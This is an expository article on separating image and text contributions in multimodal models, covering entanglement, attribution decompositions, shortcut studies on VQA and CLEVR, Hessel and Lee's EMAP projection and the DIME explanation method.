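# Synthetic benchmarks for separating what image and text contribute to a multimodal model

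## Why image and text are hard to tell apart inside one model

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality. The most common pairing is an image and text, such as a photograph and a question about it, or an X-ray and a clinical note. The model converts both into lists of numbers, combines them in a step called fusion, and computes an answer. After fusion, it is hard to tell whether the answer came from the image, the text or the two together, and just as hard to tell what any of the internal numbers represents. Researchers have developed methods meant to answer these questions, and controlled synthetic benchmarks are a way to check those methods. Benchmark designers generate the images and texts by a rule they choose, so they know in advance what each input contributes and can check whether a method's results are correct.

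### From pixels and words to vectors

Neural networks compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each. An image usually goes through a separate network, called an encoder, which divides it into small patches and outputs vectors that describe their content. Model designs differ mainly in what they do with these vectors next.

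CLIP encodes images and text separately and compares them only at the end. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder outputs one vector, and the score of a pair is the cosine similarity of its two vectors, which is high when they point in the same direction. A batch of N true pairs allows N² pairings. Training raises the similarity of the N true ones and lowers that of the other N² − N. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs, which gave about a billion wrong pairings. The result is a shared space in which a photograph of a dog lies near a sentence about a dog. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, classify this as a design without cross-modal fusion, efficient for retrieval but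 less suited to fine-grained reasoning.

The other common design feeds the image into a language model. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, multiplies the output Z of CLIP's image encoder by a learned matrix W. The resulting vectors, H = WZ, have the same length as the language model's word vectors, so the language model can process them as though they were words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which an image becomes 576 of these vectors, or visual tokens, which join the text tokens in a single sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen 2.5 VL similarly, with the patch vectors entering the language model's context like any other token.

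The language model then combines the image and text. In each of its layers, an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions to the vector at each position. After enough layers, the vector at the last word of "what colour is the bus?" may encode the question, the bus and its redness together. Training does nothing to keep these separate. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA to raise the probability of the correct answer, and that objective doesn't penalise a network for blending its inputs as long as its answers are correct.

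Some recent models have no separate image encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B multiplies raw blocks of 48 by 48 pixels by one matrix and passes the result straight to the language model. The early layers still process the image largely independently of the text, although the design allows the two to mix from the first layer. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave the model 797 photographs with no caption, a matching caption or mismatched ones. The caption hardly affected the vectors at the image positions until layer 12 of 48, so the early layers had become a kind of encoder. Most models still use a pretrained encoder. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from their own training runs that encoder-free models will catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly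 a thousandth of the amount used to train recent flagship models.

### What interpretation tries to find out

Interpreting a multimodal model partly means determining how much of its answer to credit to the image and how much to the text. The share that belongs to one modality is its modality contribution. The part that cannot be expressed as the sum of an image effect and a text effect is cross-modal interaction. An attribution method tries to quantify these by assigning shares of the output to parts of the input, such as pixels or words.

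A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test what information it can read from them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In an intervention, researchers change an internal vector, run the remaining layers and check whether the answer changes. A circuit is a connected set of features that accounts for some behaviour.

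### Three places where entanglement can lie

Separating what image and text contribute would be fairly easy if the two modalities stayed apart. When they don't, researchers call them entangled, but they use the term for three conditions that can occur separately. The modalities can be entangled in the data, in the function the model computes, or in the model's representations. In a toy example that distinguishes these conditions, the image shows one bit, a (a white square for 0, a black one for 1), and the text states another bit, b.

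Suppose that a always equals b, as when a caption repeats what the picture shows, and that the correct answer is their common value. Image and text then carry the same information, which is entanglement in the data. At least four different models get every example right:

| What the model computes | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=1 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (image only) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
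| b (text only) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a AND b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dataset contains only the matched pairs, on which the four models agree, so measuring accuracy on it cannot determine which bit a model uses. Testing the mismatched pairs distinguishes all four. A trained model's behavior can therefore be determined even when the data is ambiguous, as long as one is free to construct inputs. This is harder with real pictures. Two bits have only four combinations, and testing them all fully determines the function, whereas a photograph with the wrong caption is one unusual input among endlessly many, and a model may treat it differently from the ordinary inputs one wants to understand.

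Real datasets are less extreme than this, but they still differ in how much they rely on the image and the text. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025) describes AI2D, a collection of questions about diagrams, as reliant on the text, and MMBench, a general test of vision-language models, as reliant on the image. In POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a picture, the answer mostly depends on the image and text together.

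Entanglement in the function is a different matter. Let a and b be independent coin flips, and let the answer be a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Neither bit alone predicts the answer better than chance, so a model that is always right must use both. How should one divide the credit? The usual approach is to replace a modality with some reference value and see what happens to the output. For a model f, an input (a, b) and a reference (a′, b′), this gives

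- image effect = f(a, b′) − f(a′, b′)
- text effect = f(a′, b) − f(a′, b′)
- interaction = f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′)

and the three add up to the whole change, f(a, b) − f(a′, b′).

For the input a=1, b=0, the answer is 1. With the reference (0, 0), the image effect is 1 and the other two terms are 0, so the image gets all the credit. With the reference (0, 1), the image effect is −1, the text effect is −1 and the interaction is 2. Averaging over all four possible references gives 0 for both separate effects and ½ for the interaction. The model is the same in every case. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), who use this decomposition in *Which Modality Decides?*, point out that ordinary Shapley values, a popular game-theory method for dividing credit, assign half of the interaction to each modality. In the averaged case, the image and the text each get ¼. This even split comes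 from the Shapley convention, though it can look like a discovery about the model.

The interaction term is zero for every input and every reference only if the function is additive, meaning f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) for some g and h. In an additive model, the image has the same effect regardless of the text, so an attribution method has a definite quantity to measure. In any other model, how much the image contributed is defined only for a particular text. This applies even to CLIP's similarity score, which multiplies numbers from the image encoder by numbers from the text encoder and adds the products, although neither encoder receives the other's input.

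Entanglement in the representation means that the same internal dimensions carry both modalities. For example, a model might encode an image bit a and a text bit b in two internal numbers, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b. Neither number represents only the image or only the text, and an intervention on h₁ disturbs the record of both bits. Yet a linear probe can recover a exactly, as (h₁ + h₂)/2. If the model outputs that quantity, the text has no influence on the answer, even though the representation mixes both modalities. A linear probe can recover b just as easily, although b has no effect on the output, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information it recovers.

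A probe may detect harmful content in an image-text pair very reliably even when the signal it picks up reflects only the text. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) recommends comparing the original pair with image-only and text-only versions to see whether the signal is specific to the combination.

In large models, image and text information seems to mix in the deeper layers. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could perfectly separate image tokens from text tokens as they entered the language model, in every model and dataset tested. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, a smaller Google model with an image encoder, and found features that combine visual and semantic content only from about layer 20 of 34. Earlier studies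 also placed most of the alignment between image and text in the middle to late layers, according to the literature review in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), although that paper's title indicates the opposite.

Researchers can still try to sort a model's internals by modality. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) triggers the same piece of knowledge by text, by image and by both, takes the 50, 100 or 1,000 neurons that contribute most in each setting, and measures how far the three sets overlap. Neither "text" nor "image" applies as a label to the neurons in the overlap. The meaning of "entangled" also varies between papers. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) calls CLIP itself entangled because its single vector per modality does not separate the content that image and text share from the content that belongs to only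 one of them.

The two bits also provide cases in which we know which modality a model must use. If a and b are independent and the answer is a, then any model that is always right must be using the image, because the text contains no information about a. If the answer is b, the model must be using the text, by the same reasoning. If the answer is the pair (a, b), it must be using both.

Hasić and colleagues built this case with richer inputs. They paired a coloured handwritten digit a with a text record containing a number b, drew the two independently so that all 100 combinations were equally common, and trained separate classifiers to output a, b or the pair. Test accuracies were 95.4%, 100% and 95.0%. The text carries no information about a, so an attribution method that credits the text for the answers of the classifier for a is wrong. The classifier for the pair is slightly harder to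 interpret. A model that processes the image and text separately gives each pair a probability equal to the product of an image probability and a text probability. The logarithm of this product is additive, but the product itself is not, so whether such a model shows any interaction depends on the scale used to measure its output.

### Agarwal's case against separate explanations

Most explanation methods were designed for models with a single modality, and the easy way to explain a multimodal model is to run one of them on the image and another on the text. In the position paper *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that researchers should stop relying on this practice because it produces misleading explanations.

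In the main example, a clinical model predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a written report. A standard pipeline produces a heatmap over the cloudy parts of the lungs and, separately, highlights words such as "cough". Both maps look sensible because clinicians associate these signs with pneumonia. But the maps don't show whether the model combined the two sources properly or ignored the X-ray and relied on the word "cough", which often accompanies the pneumonia label in training data. A clinician who looks at the heatmap may wrongly conclude that the model checked the diagnosis against the X-ray. Agarwal objects to attention weights on similar grounds, since they show where signals travel but not whether those signals affected the prediction.

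This argument seems right for maps that rank pixels only against other pixels, because such a map has a brightest region even if the whole image has next to no effect on the answer. The argument has less force against methods that put pixels and words on one scale. Sim and colleagues describe one, MM-SHAP, which masks image and text tokens together and measures the change in the output probability. A method of this kind can at least show that the X-ray had almost no effect. But it still requires a decision about how to treat the interaction between image and text, and there is no neutral way to make that decision in the XOR case.

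Agarwal's own remedy begins with ablation, which replaces modality m with a neutral reference, such as a blank image, and measures the resulting change in the output, Δf. The explanation for that modality should then change by at least αΔf − β, for some constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0. This condition sets only a lower limit, so it does not rule out an explanation that changes a lot when the image has no effect on the output, although Agarwal wants to exclude that as well. Δf can also understate a modality's contribution. Suppose a model computes a OR b on the input (1, 1), with 0 as the reference. Removing either the image or the text leaves the output at 1, so both seem irrelevant, but removing both changes the output to 0. Data in which a always equals b allow for such a model.

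Agarwal writes that fusion layers often entangle information "in ways that defy clean causal intervention", so altering the activation of one modality may have unpredictable effects on the joint representation. Agarwal adds that multimodal models have no analogue to the circuits found in language models. The underlying concern is the same as with h₁, where a single change moves both bits.

It has not held up as a general claim. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) notes that, even before Agarwal wrote, researchers had applied causal tracing to the image-text model BLIP and found that integration happens late. It also grants that fused streams make such work hard. Yang and colleagues went further in Gemma-3-4B by replacing one component of every layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the component's computation using separate features.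 They then traced how these features feed one another. Given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", they suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on those they had found for Earth, and the output changed to Earth. This was a direct intervention on a circuit, but in only one model, with circuits that human experts assembled by hand and results that the researchers judged by inspection.

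On 1,142 questions that require an image, a sound clip and a text, Harwath and colleagues ran each modality separately through the early layers of Gemma-4 12B and joined the results partway through the model. Accuracy stayed near the normal 40.4% if they joined them by layer 12, but fell to the chance level of 25% if they joined them much later. The modalities can therefore be kept separate without much loss of accuracy only in the early layers, where little fusion has happened yet. In Inkling-Small, another encoder-free model, they found the mixed information in the tokens that mark the boundaries between modalities. The vectors at the image, sound and question positions stayed much the same through nearly all the layers, so an analysis of the image positions alone would have missed most of the fusion.

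Agarwal's complaint that nobody can check these explanations still applies despite the progress on circuits. When a researcher labels a feature "Mars", or uses a method to estimate that the image supplied 30% of an answer, there is usually no independent record to compare the result with. Agarwal proposes, among other things, creating synthetic multimodal tasks in which each modality's contribution is known, and testing whether explanation methods recover it.

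### What makes a benchmark controlled

A benchmark is controlled if its designers wrote the rule that links image, text and answer, and can vary one of these while holding the others fixed. Computer-generated images alone don't make a benchmark controlled. If a generator draws a red ball whenever the caption mentions one, the image and caption give the same information about the ball, so their contributions still can't be separated.

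The rule determines what the data require, but a trained model may have learned something else. It may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the data without being the evidence the task is meant to test. Scoring an interpretation method fairly therefore requires ground truth about the model as well as the data. Hasić and colleagues deliberately planted shortcuts, including a small marker in the corner of a digit image, a line of text naming a site, and a hospital stamp on chest X-rays. They then tested the trained classifiers on inputs in which the other evidence contradicted the shortcut. The classifiers followed the corner marker in 83% of cases, the site line in 77%, and the hospital stamp in 97%. The researchers used only the cases where the classifier followed the shortcut for scoring, because in the other 17% of the marker images, a method that reported no reliance on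 the marker might well have been correct.

Designers often use three terms from information theory to describe the data. Information about the answer is redundant if image and text both carry it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it appears only when the two are combined. With the two bits, the information is redundant when a = b. When the bits are independent, it is unique to the image if the answer is a, and purely synergistic if the answer is a XOR b. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives a more natural example of synergy, a question asking for the colour of the chair next to the blue couch. The text specifies which chair is meant, and the image shows its colour.

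Many rules combine these kinds of information. If the image bit a and the text bit b are independent and the answer is a AND b, then a = 0 determines the answer without the text, but when a = 1 the answer depends entirely on b. The terms also describe data, not models. If a always equals b, the information is wholly redundant, but a model trained on that data may still compute a AND b. That function contains an interaction between the two bits, which can't be detected by testing the model only on pairs where a equals b.

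## 2016 to 2020: natural datasets could not show whether models combined image and text

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about a picture, such as "How many people are waiting in the queue?" *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset that made the task a standard test, with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Within a year, researchers had found that models could do fairly well on it while making little use of the picture, even though the task seems to need both the picture and the question.

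### Shortcuts in the first VQA dataset

The people who wrote the VQA questions were looking at the images, so they mostly asked about things that were there. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without using the rest of the question or the image, scores 87% on those questions. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many".

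Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested whether models changed their answers when the image changed. They used 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 images. A model without attention gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% and 40% for two models that could attend to separate image regions. For 40% of questions, the model without attention reached its final answer after only the first half of the question.

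But a model that always gives the same answer to a question may still be using the image. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered with snow, so "snow" was always correct. A model that recognises snow and a model that has memorised the answer therefore respond identically, just as the four functions in the two-bit example agreed whenever a equalled b.

*Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) tested how well a model could answer with some of its inputs removed. It trained a simple network to judge whether an answer choice was correct, using Visual7W, a dataset with four choices per question. The network scored 52.9% from the choices alone, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 58.5% with the choices and question, 63.8% with the choices and image, and 67.1% with all three. People score 96.0%. The version without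 the question outscored the strongest earlier system in the comparison, which used both question and image and scored 62.2%. Models could therefore already use shortcuts in the image in 2016, although most of the attention went to shortcuts in the text.

These figures also show why accuracy is a poor measure of interaction between image and text. Compared with using the answer choices alone, adding the question raises accuracy by 5.6 points, adding the image raises it by 10.9, and adding both raises it by 14.2, which is less than the 16.5-point sum of the separate gains. The network may still have combined them, because redundant information makes the joint gain smaller than the sum and synergistic information makes it larger. A dataset with plenty of both can therefore produce the same joint gain as a dataset with neither.

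### VQA 2.0 and paired images

Goyal and colleagues tried to stop models from answering from the text alone by giving each question a second image with a different answer. Doing so requires evening out P(A | Q), the distribution of answers for a given question. Making all answers equally common across the dataset would not have been enough, because a model could still learn that questions starting with "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time.

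For each question, crowd workers saw the 24 images most similar to the original image and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA 2.0, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. If every question had exactly two images with two different answers, a model that received only the question could be right at most half the time.

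The actual dataset is not perfectly paired. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second image, often because the question concerned something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. A question-only model trained on VQA 2.0 still got 67% of the yes/no questions right, whereas perfect pairing would have limited it to 50%.

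The paired images still revealed weaknesses in existing models. Goyal and colleagues trained the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge on the old data and found that it scored 60.4% on the old data but 54.2% on the new, balanced data. Training on the full balanced set raised the latter score to 59.1%. Before training on balanced data, another model gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs. Training lowered this to 49.4%, but the model still answered correctly for both images in only 17.7% of pairs.

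Pairing makes the image matter, but a model can often answer paired questions correctly by adding a score from the image to a score from the text. Suppose the question "What sport is this?" raises the scores of all sports equally, a picture of a tennis match raises the score of "tennis", and a paired picture of a baseball game raises the score of "baseball". The model then gets both right without any interaction between image and text. Addition fails when "Is the bus red?" and "Is the bus blue?" are each asked about a red bus and a blue bus. The four correct answers follow the XOR pattern, so no sum of an image score and a text score gets all four right. VQA 2.0 has no labels that separate these two kinds of question.

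### CLEVR and rendered scenes

Generating scenes by computer gives researchers much tighter control than searching through photographs. For *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) generated 100,000 images and nearly a million questions about them. They named the dataset partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

Each image starts as a randomly sampled list of three to ten objects, each with a shape, size, material, colour and position. Graphics software then renders the list as an image. Each question corresponds to a small program. For example, "How many red things are there?" corresponds to `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`. Running the program on the list of objects gives the correct answer. The generator discards questions until the answers within each family of similar questions are roughly equally common.

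This worked for many question types. A network that received only the question got about 12.5% of colour questions right, which is chance for eight colours. Some bias remained in other types. The same network scored 60% on whether an object exists, where chance is 50%, and 42% on counting, where always giving the most common answer scores 35%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that questions with longer descriptions, such as "large red cube", more often have the answer "no".

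CLEVR controls the scene but doesn't make image and text independent, because its generator uses the list of objects to determine which questions are valid. It can produce a question about the colour of the cube to the right of the sphere only if the scene contains a sphere with exactly one cube to its right. The question therefore carries information about the image, even when it gives no hint of the answer. Swapping questions between images leaves many of them without an answer, which makes it hard to test the mismatched combinations that distinguished the models in the two-bit example.

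This dependence makes one of CLEVR's best experiments hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues trained models on scenes in which cubes had four of the colours and cylinders had the other four, then tested them on scenes with the two palettes swapped. The best model's accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, so it had learned the planted link between shape and colour. But a question about a cube's colour often contains the word "cube", so the model could have guessed the colour from that word or from the shape in the picture, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show which it used.

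The programs also can't show whether a model combined image and text. A program gives one sequence of steps that leads to the answer, but the model may have used different steps. For example, if a scene has two cubes and both are brown, a model can answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without working out which cube is meant. The image also always holds the facts, while the question only selects among them, so the designers could not move a fact from one modality to the other and check whether a measure of modality contribution changed to match.

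### Hessel and Lee's projection

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, removed the interaction between image and text from a model's output instead of changing the dataset. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), needs only one trained model. Researchers had usually compared two models, one that could only add image and text effects and one that could combine them freely, and took a higher score for the second as evidence of interaction. Hessel and Lee argued that the second model might score higher for other reasons, such as a luckier choice of training settings.

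Take N test examples, each with a text tᵢ and an image vᵢ, and run the model f on all N² combinations of a text and an image, including the mismatched ones. The projected output for example i is

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

The first term averages the model's output over all texts for a fixed image, and the second averages it over all images for a fixed text. Both include the model's overall average output, so the third term subtracts it once. (One equation in the paper adds this term, but the algorithm and worked example subtract it.) For a classifier, EMAP applies the same calculation to the score for each possible answer.

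In an additive model, the projection changes nothing. Suppose the output is 1 for the first image and first text, the second image adds 3, and the second text adds 1:

| Additive model | Text 1 | Text 2 | Average for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Image 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average for the text | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 (grand mean) |

For image 2 and text 1, the projection is 4.5 + 2.5 − 3 = 4, the original value. The other three cells also come out unchanged. XOR, with outputs of plus and minus 1, behaves very differently:

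| XOR model | Text 1 | Text 2 | Average for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average for the text | 0 | 0 | 0 (grand mean) |

Every average is zero, so every projected output is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, which gives no basis for choosing a class. The difference f − f̂ is the interaction term from the previous section, averaged over all references.

Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive function comes closer to the model, measured by total squared error over the N² combinations. To do so, they minimised Σ(f(tᵢ, vⱼ) − τᵢ − φⱼ)² over the text scores τᵢ and image scores φⱼ. This error is convex, so setting its derivatives to zero gives the minimum. Adding a constant to every τ and subtracting it from every φ does not change their sums, so the projected outputs are unique. The main drawback is that the procedure needs N² model runs, but repeating it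 on random samples of, say, 500 examples reduces that number.

Researchers usually use EMAP to compare a model's accuracy before and after the projection. A large drop means that the interaction was helping. No drop is harder to interpret, because a model can contain an interaction and still keep its accuracy. For example, if a model computes a AND b with outputs of 0 and 1, its projected values are −0.25 for (0, 0), 0.25 for the two mixed inputs and 0.75 for (1, 1), so a cutoff of 0.5 still classifies all four inputs correctly. Hessel and Lee note that additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible functions of one image bit and one text bit, all except XOR and its opposite. With three bits per modality, they sampled more than 5 million random logical functions and found none that an additive model fitted perfectly.

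They first checked the method on synthetic data. They drew pairs of random vectors, labelled each pair by whether its dot product was positive or negative, and transformed the two vectors into a mock image and a mock text. The label depends on how the vectors line up, so neither one predicts it alone. A neural network reached 99.0% accuracy on this task and fell to 53.8% after projection, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second type of classifier fell from 99.6% to 49.4%.

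The projection also caused large drops in accuracy on natural datasets that had been balanced against shortcuts. LXMERT, a pretrained image-text model, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another balanced set of questions about photographs. Always giving the most common answer scores 23.4% on VQA 2.0 and 18.1% on GQA, so LXMERT kept a good part of its accuracy without any interaction between image and text.

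Hessel and Lee then tested models on seven tasks that nobody had balanced, all based on social media posts. For each task, they compared a linear model, which is additive, with the best model that allowed interactions, before and after projection. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. F1 combines the share of relevant cases that a model finds (recall) with the share of its reported cases that are correct (precision).

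| Task | Metric | Linear model | Best interactive model | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent of the post | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: how image and caption combine in meaning | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation of image and caption | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: relation of image and text | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which post is more popular | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
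| Twitter: sentiment, first dataset | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, second dataset | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On six of the seven tasks, removing the interaction changed the score by less than half a point, and the model and its projection had the same most likely label in more than 95% of cases. The clearest case is the second sentiment dataset, where the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points and all but 0.2 points of that gain remained after projection. Most of the gain must therefore have come from extracting more from each modality separately, though researchers would normally have credited it to the model's ability to combine image and text.

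The exception was judging how a tweet's text relates to its image, where the projection lowered the score by 2.4 points. Retraining the model with a different random seed changed the score by only 0.2 points, so the drop probably reflects a real interaction between image and text.

Hessel and Lee concluded that better performance often can't be credited to cross-modal interactions, even in models capable of them, and recommended that researchers report the projected score of their best model. They did not conclude that the tasks need no interaction, since the models might have had too few examples to learn it or might have processed each modality too poorly to reveal the patterns that matter in combination. EMAP describes a particular model on a particular dataset and can't show which of these explanations is correct. The explanation method DIME later applied the same split to individual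 predictions.

### Twenty-three benchmarks in 2025

Newer models and benchmarks have not removed the problem. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan et al., September 2025) measured how much 23 multiple-choice benchmarks depend on the image, the question and their interaction. It tested the 8, 13 and 34 billion parameter versions of the open model Cambrian-1 and took a majority vote of their answers.

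Madaan and colleagues tested each benchmark under four conditions: the original pairs, the correct question with a random image, the correct image with a random question, and a random image with a random question. The last condition gives a baseline for guessing. They preferred random replacements to blank ones because a blank image is unlike anything the model normally receives and may cause odd behaviour. When they replaced a question, they kept the original answer choices. In one example, they replaced a question about the relationship between two creatures with one about the location of a giraffe, but the choices were still "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory", and the model still picked "symbiotic". The "image-only" condition therefore gives the model both the image and the answer choices, as the Visual7W experiment did nine years earlier.

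Given the correct question but a random image, the models beat the guessing baseline by 34.9 points on AI2D (diagram questions), 26 on GQA, 17.5 on ScienceQA (school science questions) and 11.4 on MMMU (college-level problems). Given the correct image but a random question, they beat it by 41 points on MMBench. Only four benchmarks, MME, POPE, COCO and V*, seemed to require both inputs. This list is uncertain, because the paper's opening figure also includes V* among the benchmarks with text and image shortcuts. On COCO, the models scored close to chance overall without the right image, but they could often answer questions about relative location from the text.

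MME and POPE make shortcuts less effective by pairing the same images with both questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". This reverses the design of VQA 2.0, which keeps the question fixed and varies the image.

Several benchmarks designed to prevent text shortcuts, including TextVQA, SEED-Bench and MMVP, have strong image shortcuts. Madaan and colleagues describe this as an unintended consequence of the effort to remove text bias. The evidence for that cause is weaker than the evidence for the shortcuts themselves, because the study didn't compare the same questions before and after balancing, and Visual7W had an image shortcut without any such effort. Designers may simply have checked for text shortcuts and not for image shortcuts. Some have started to check for both. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, tests models without the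 image and also without the question.

Larger models relied on the shortcuts at least as much as smaller models. On MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter model scored higher than smaller ones on the original image-question pairs, but also when only the image or only the question was correct. Qwen models from 2025 scored about ten percent higher than Cambrian-1 on MMBench, and their image-only scores were also significantly higher.

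### What removing an input can and cannot measure

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found text shortcuts in much stronger models by testing four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat all the frontier models on the benchmark's held-out test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

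That 70–80% includes answers that a model could get right by guessing, so it is not the share that came from the text. Suppose a model scores 60% with the image and 45% without it on questions with four choices. It keeps 75% of its accuracy without the image. But guessing alone would score 25%, and above that level the model keeps only 20 of 35 points, or 57%. The estimate of what the text contributes also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that the same models scored markedly lower on the same questions when told that the image was missing and asked to guess.

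Some benchmarks do depend heavily on the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces one on which six open models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower without the image. But a large drop does not necessarily mean that the text contains little useful information. In one yes/no test in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy fell from 94% to 50% because it answered "no" to every question without the image. Half of the correct answers were "no", so any constant answer would have scored 50%.

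All these measurements depend on the dataset, the model and the test procedure together. If a model answers correctly without the image, the text was sufficient for that model, but it may still use the image when one is present. When two methods disagree about how much the image contributes, natural data provide no correct value to check them against.

Hessel and Lee's random vectors avoid this difficulty because the labels depend only on the interaction between image and text, so a model with 99% accuracy must be using that interaction. But the dataset can test only whether a method detects interaction. Testing whether a method also measures the separate effects correctly requires data into which the designers have built an image effect, a text effect and an interaction.

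## 2022: a synthetic task with known separate and joint effects

In *DIME*, Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022) created data with all three of these effects to test a new explanation method, also called DIME (disentangled multimodal explanations). The method extends Hessel and Lee's projection to individual predictions. It splits a model's output into a part that image and text supply separately and a part that depends on their combination, then estimates which image regions and words matter for each part.

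### Why the split is unique

DIME writes the score that a model M gives to one possible answer as

M(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂)

where x₁ is the image and x₂ the text. The score is a logit, the number a classifier computes before converting its scores to probabilities.

This equation alone doesn't determine the separate and joint effects, because one can move effects from one term to another. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the function x + y + xy. Written this way, the function seems to have an effect of x, an effect of y and an interaction xy. But it also equals (1 + x)(1 + y) − 1, which looks like an interaction with no separate effects.

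DIME rules out this freedom by requiring the interaction g₁₂ to average to zero over all images for any fixed text, and over all texts for any fixed image. If g₁₂ had a positive average for some image, that image would raise the score regardless of the text, so the average would belong in g₁.

The condition makes the split unique. Write E₁ for the average over images, E₂ for the average over texts, and E₁₂ for the average over all combinations. Since g₁₂ vanishes from every average,

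- E₂M = g₁(x₁) + E₂g₂
- E₁M = E₁g₁ + g₂(x₂)
- E₁₂M = E₁g₁ + E₂g₂

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives E₁M + E₂M − E₁₂M = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). The left side depends only on the model's outputs, so the total separate effect is unique, and the interaction is the rest of M. A constant can still be moved between g₁ and g₂, but this doesn't change which pixels or words matter.

If x and y both average zero, x + y + xy splits into separate effects x and y and the interaction xy. If both average 1, the separate effects add up to 2x + 2y − 1 and the interaction is (x − 1)(y − 1). The effect of x has doubled, although the function is the same. The split therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the model, as Lengerich and colleagues emphasise.

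### From the split to pixels and words

DIME uses LIME, a common method for explaining a single prediction, to find the important parts of the input. LIME divides the input into features, such as image regions or words, alters random subsets of them many times, and records how the score changes. It then fits a linear model to these results. A feature with a large positive weight supports the answer, and one with a large negative weight counts against it.

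DIME runs LIME on the separate and joint parts of the score individually, rather than on the whole score. For each part, it alters the image with the text fixed and the text with the image fixed, which gives four explanations per prediction. In one example, LXMERT answered "glass" when asked what a table was made of. Plain LIME highlighted parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME's map of the image's separate effect highlighted the bottle, a wine glass and the table, which all suggest "glass" regardless of the question. Its map of the joint effect highlighted only the table.

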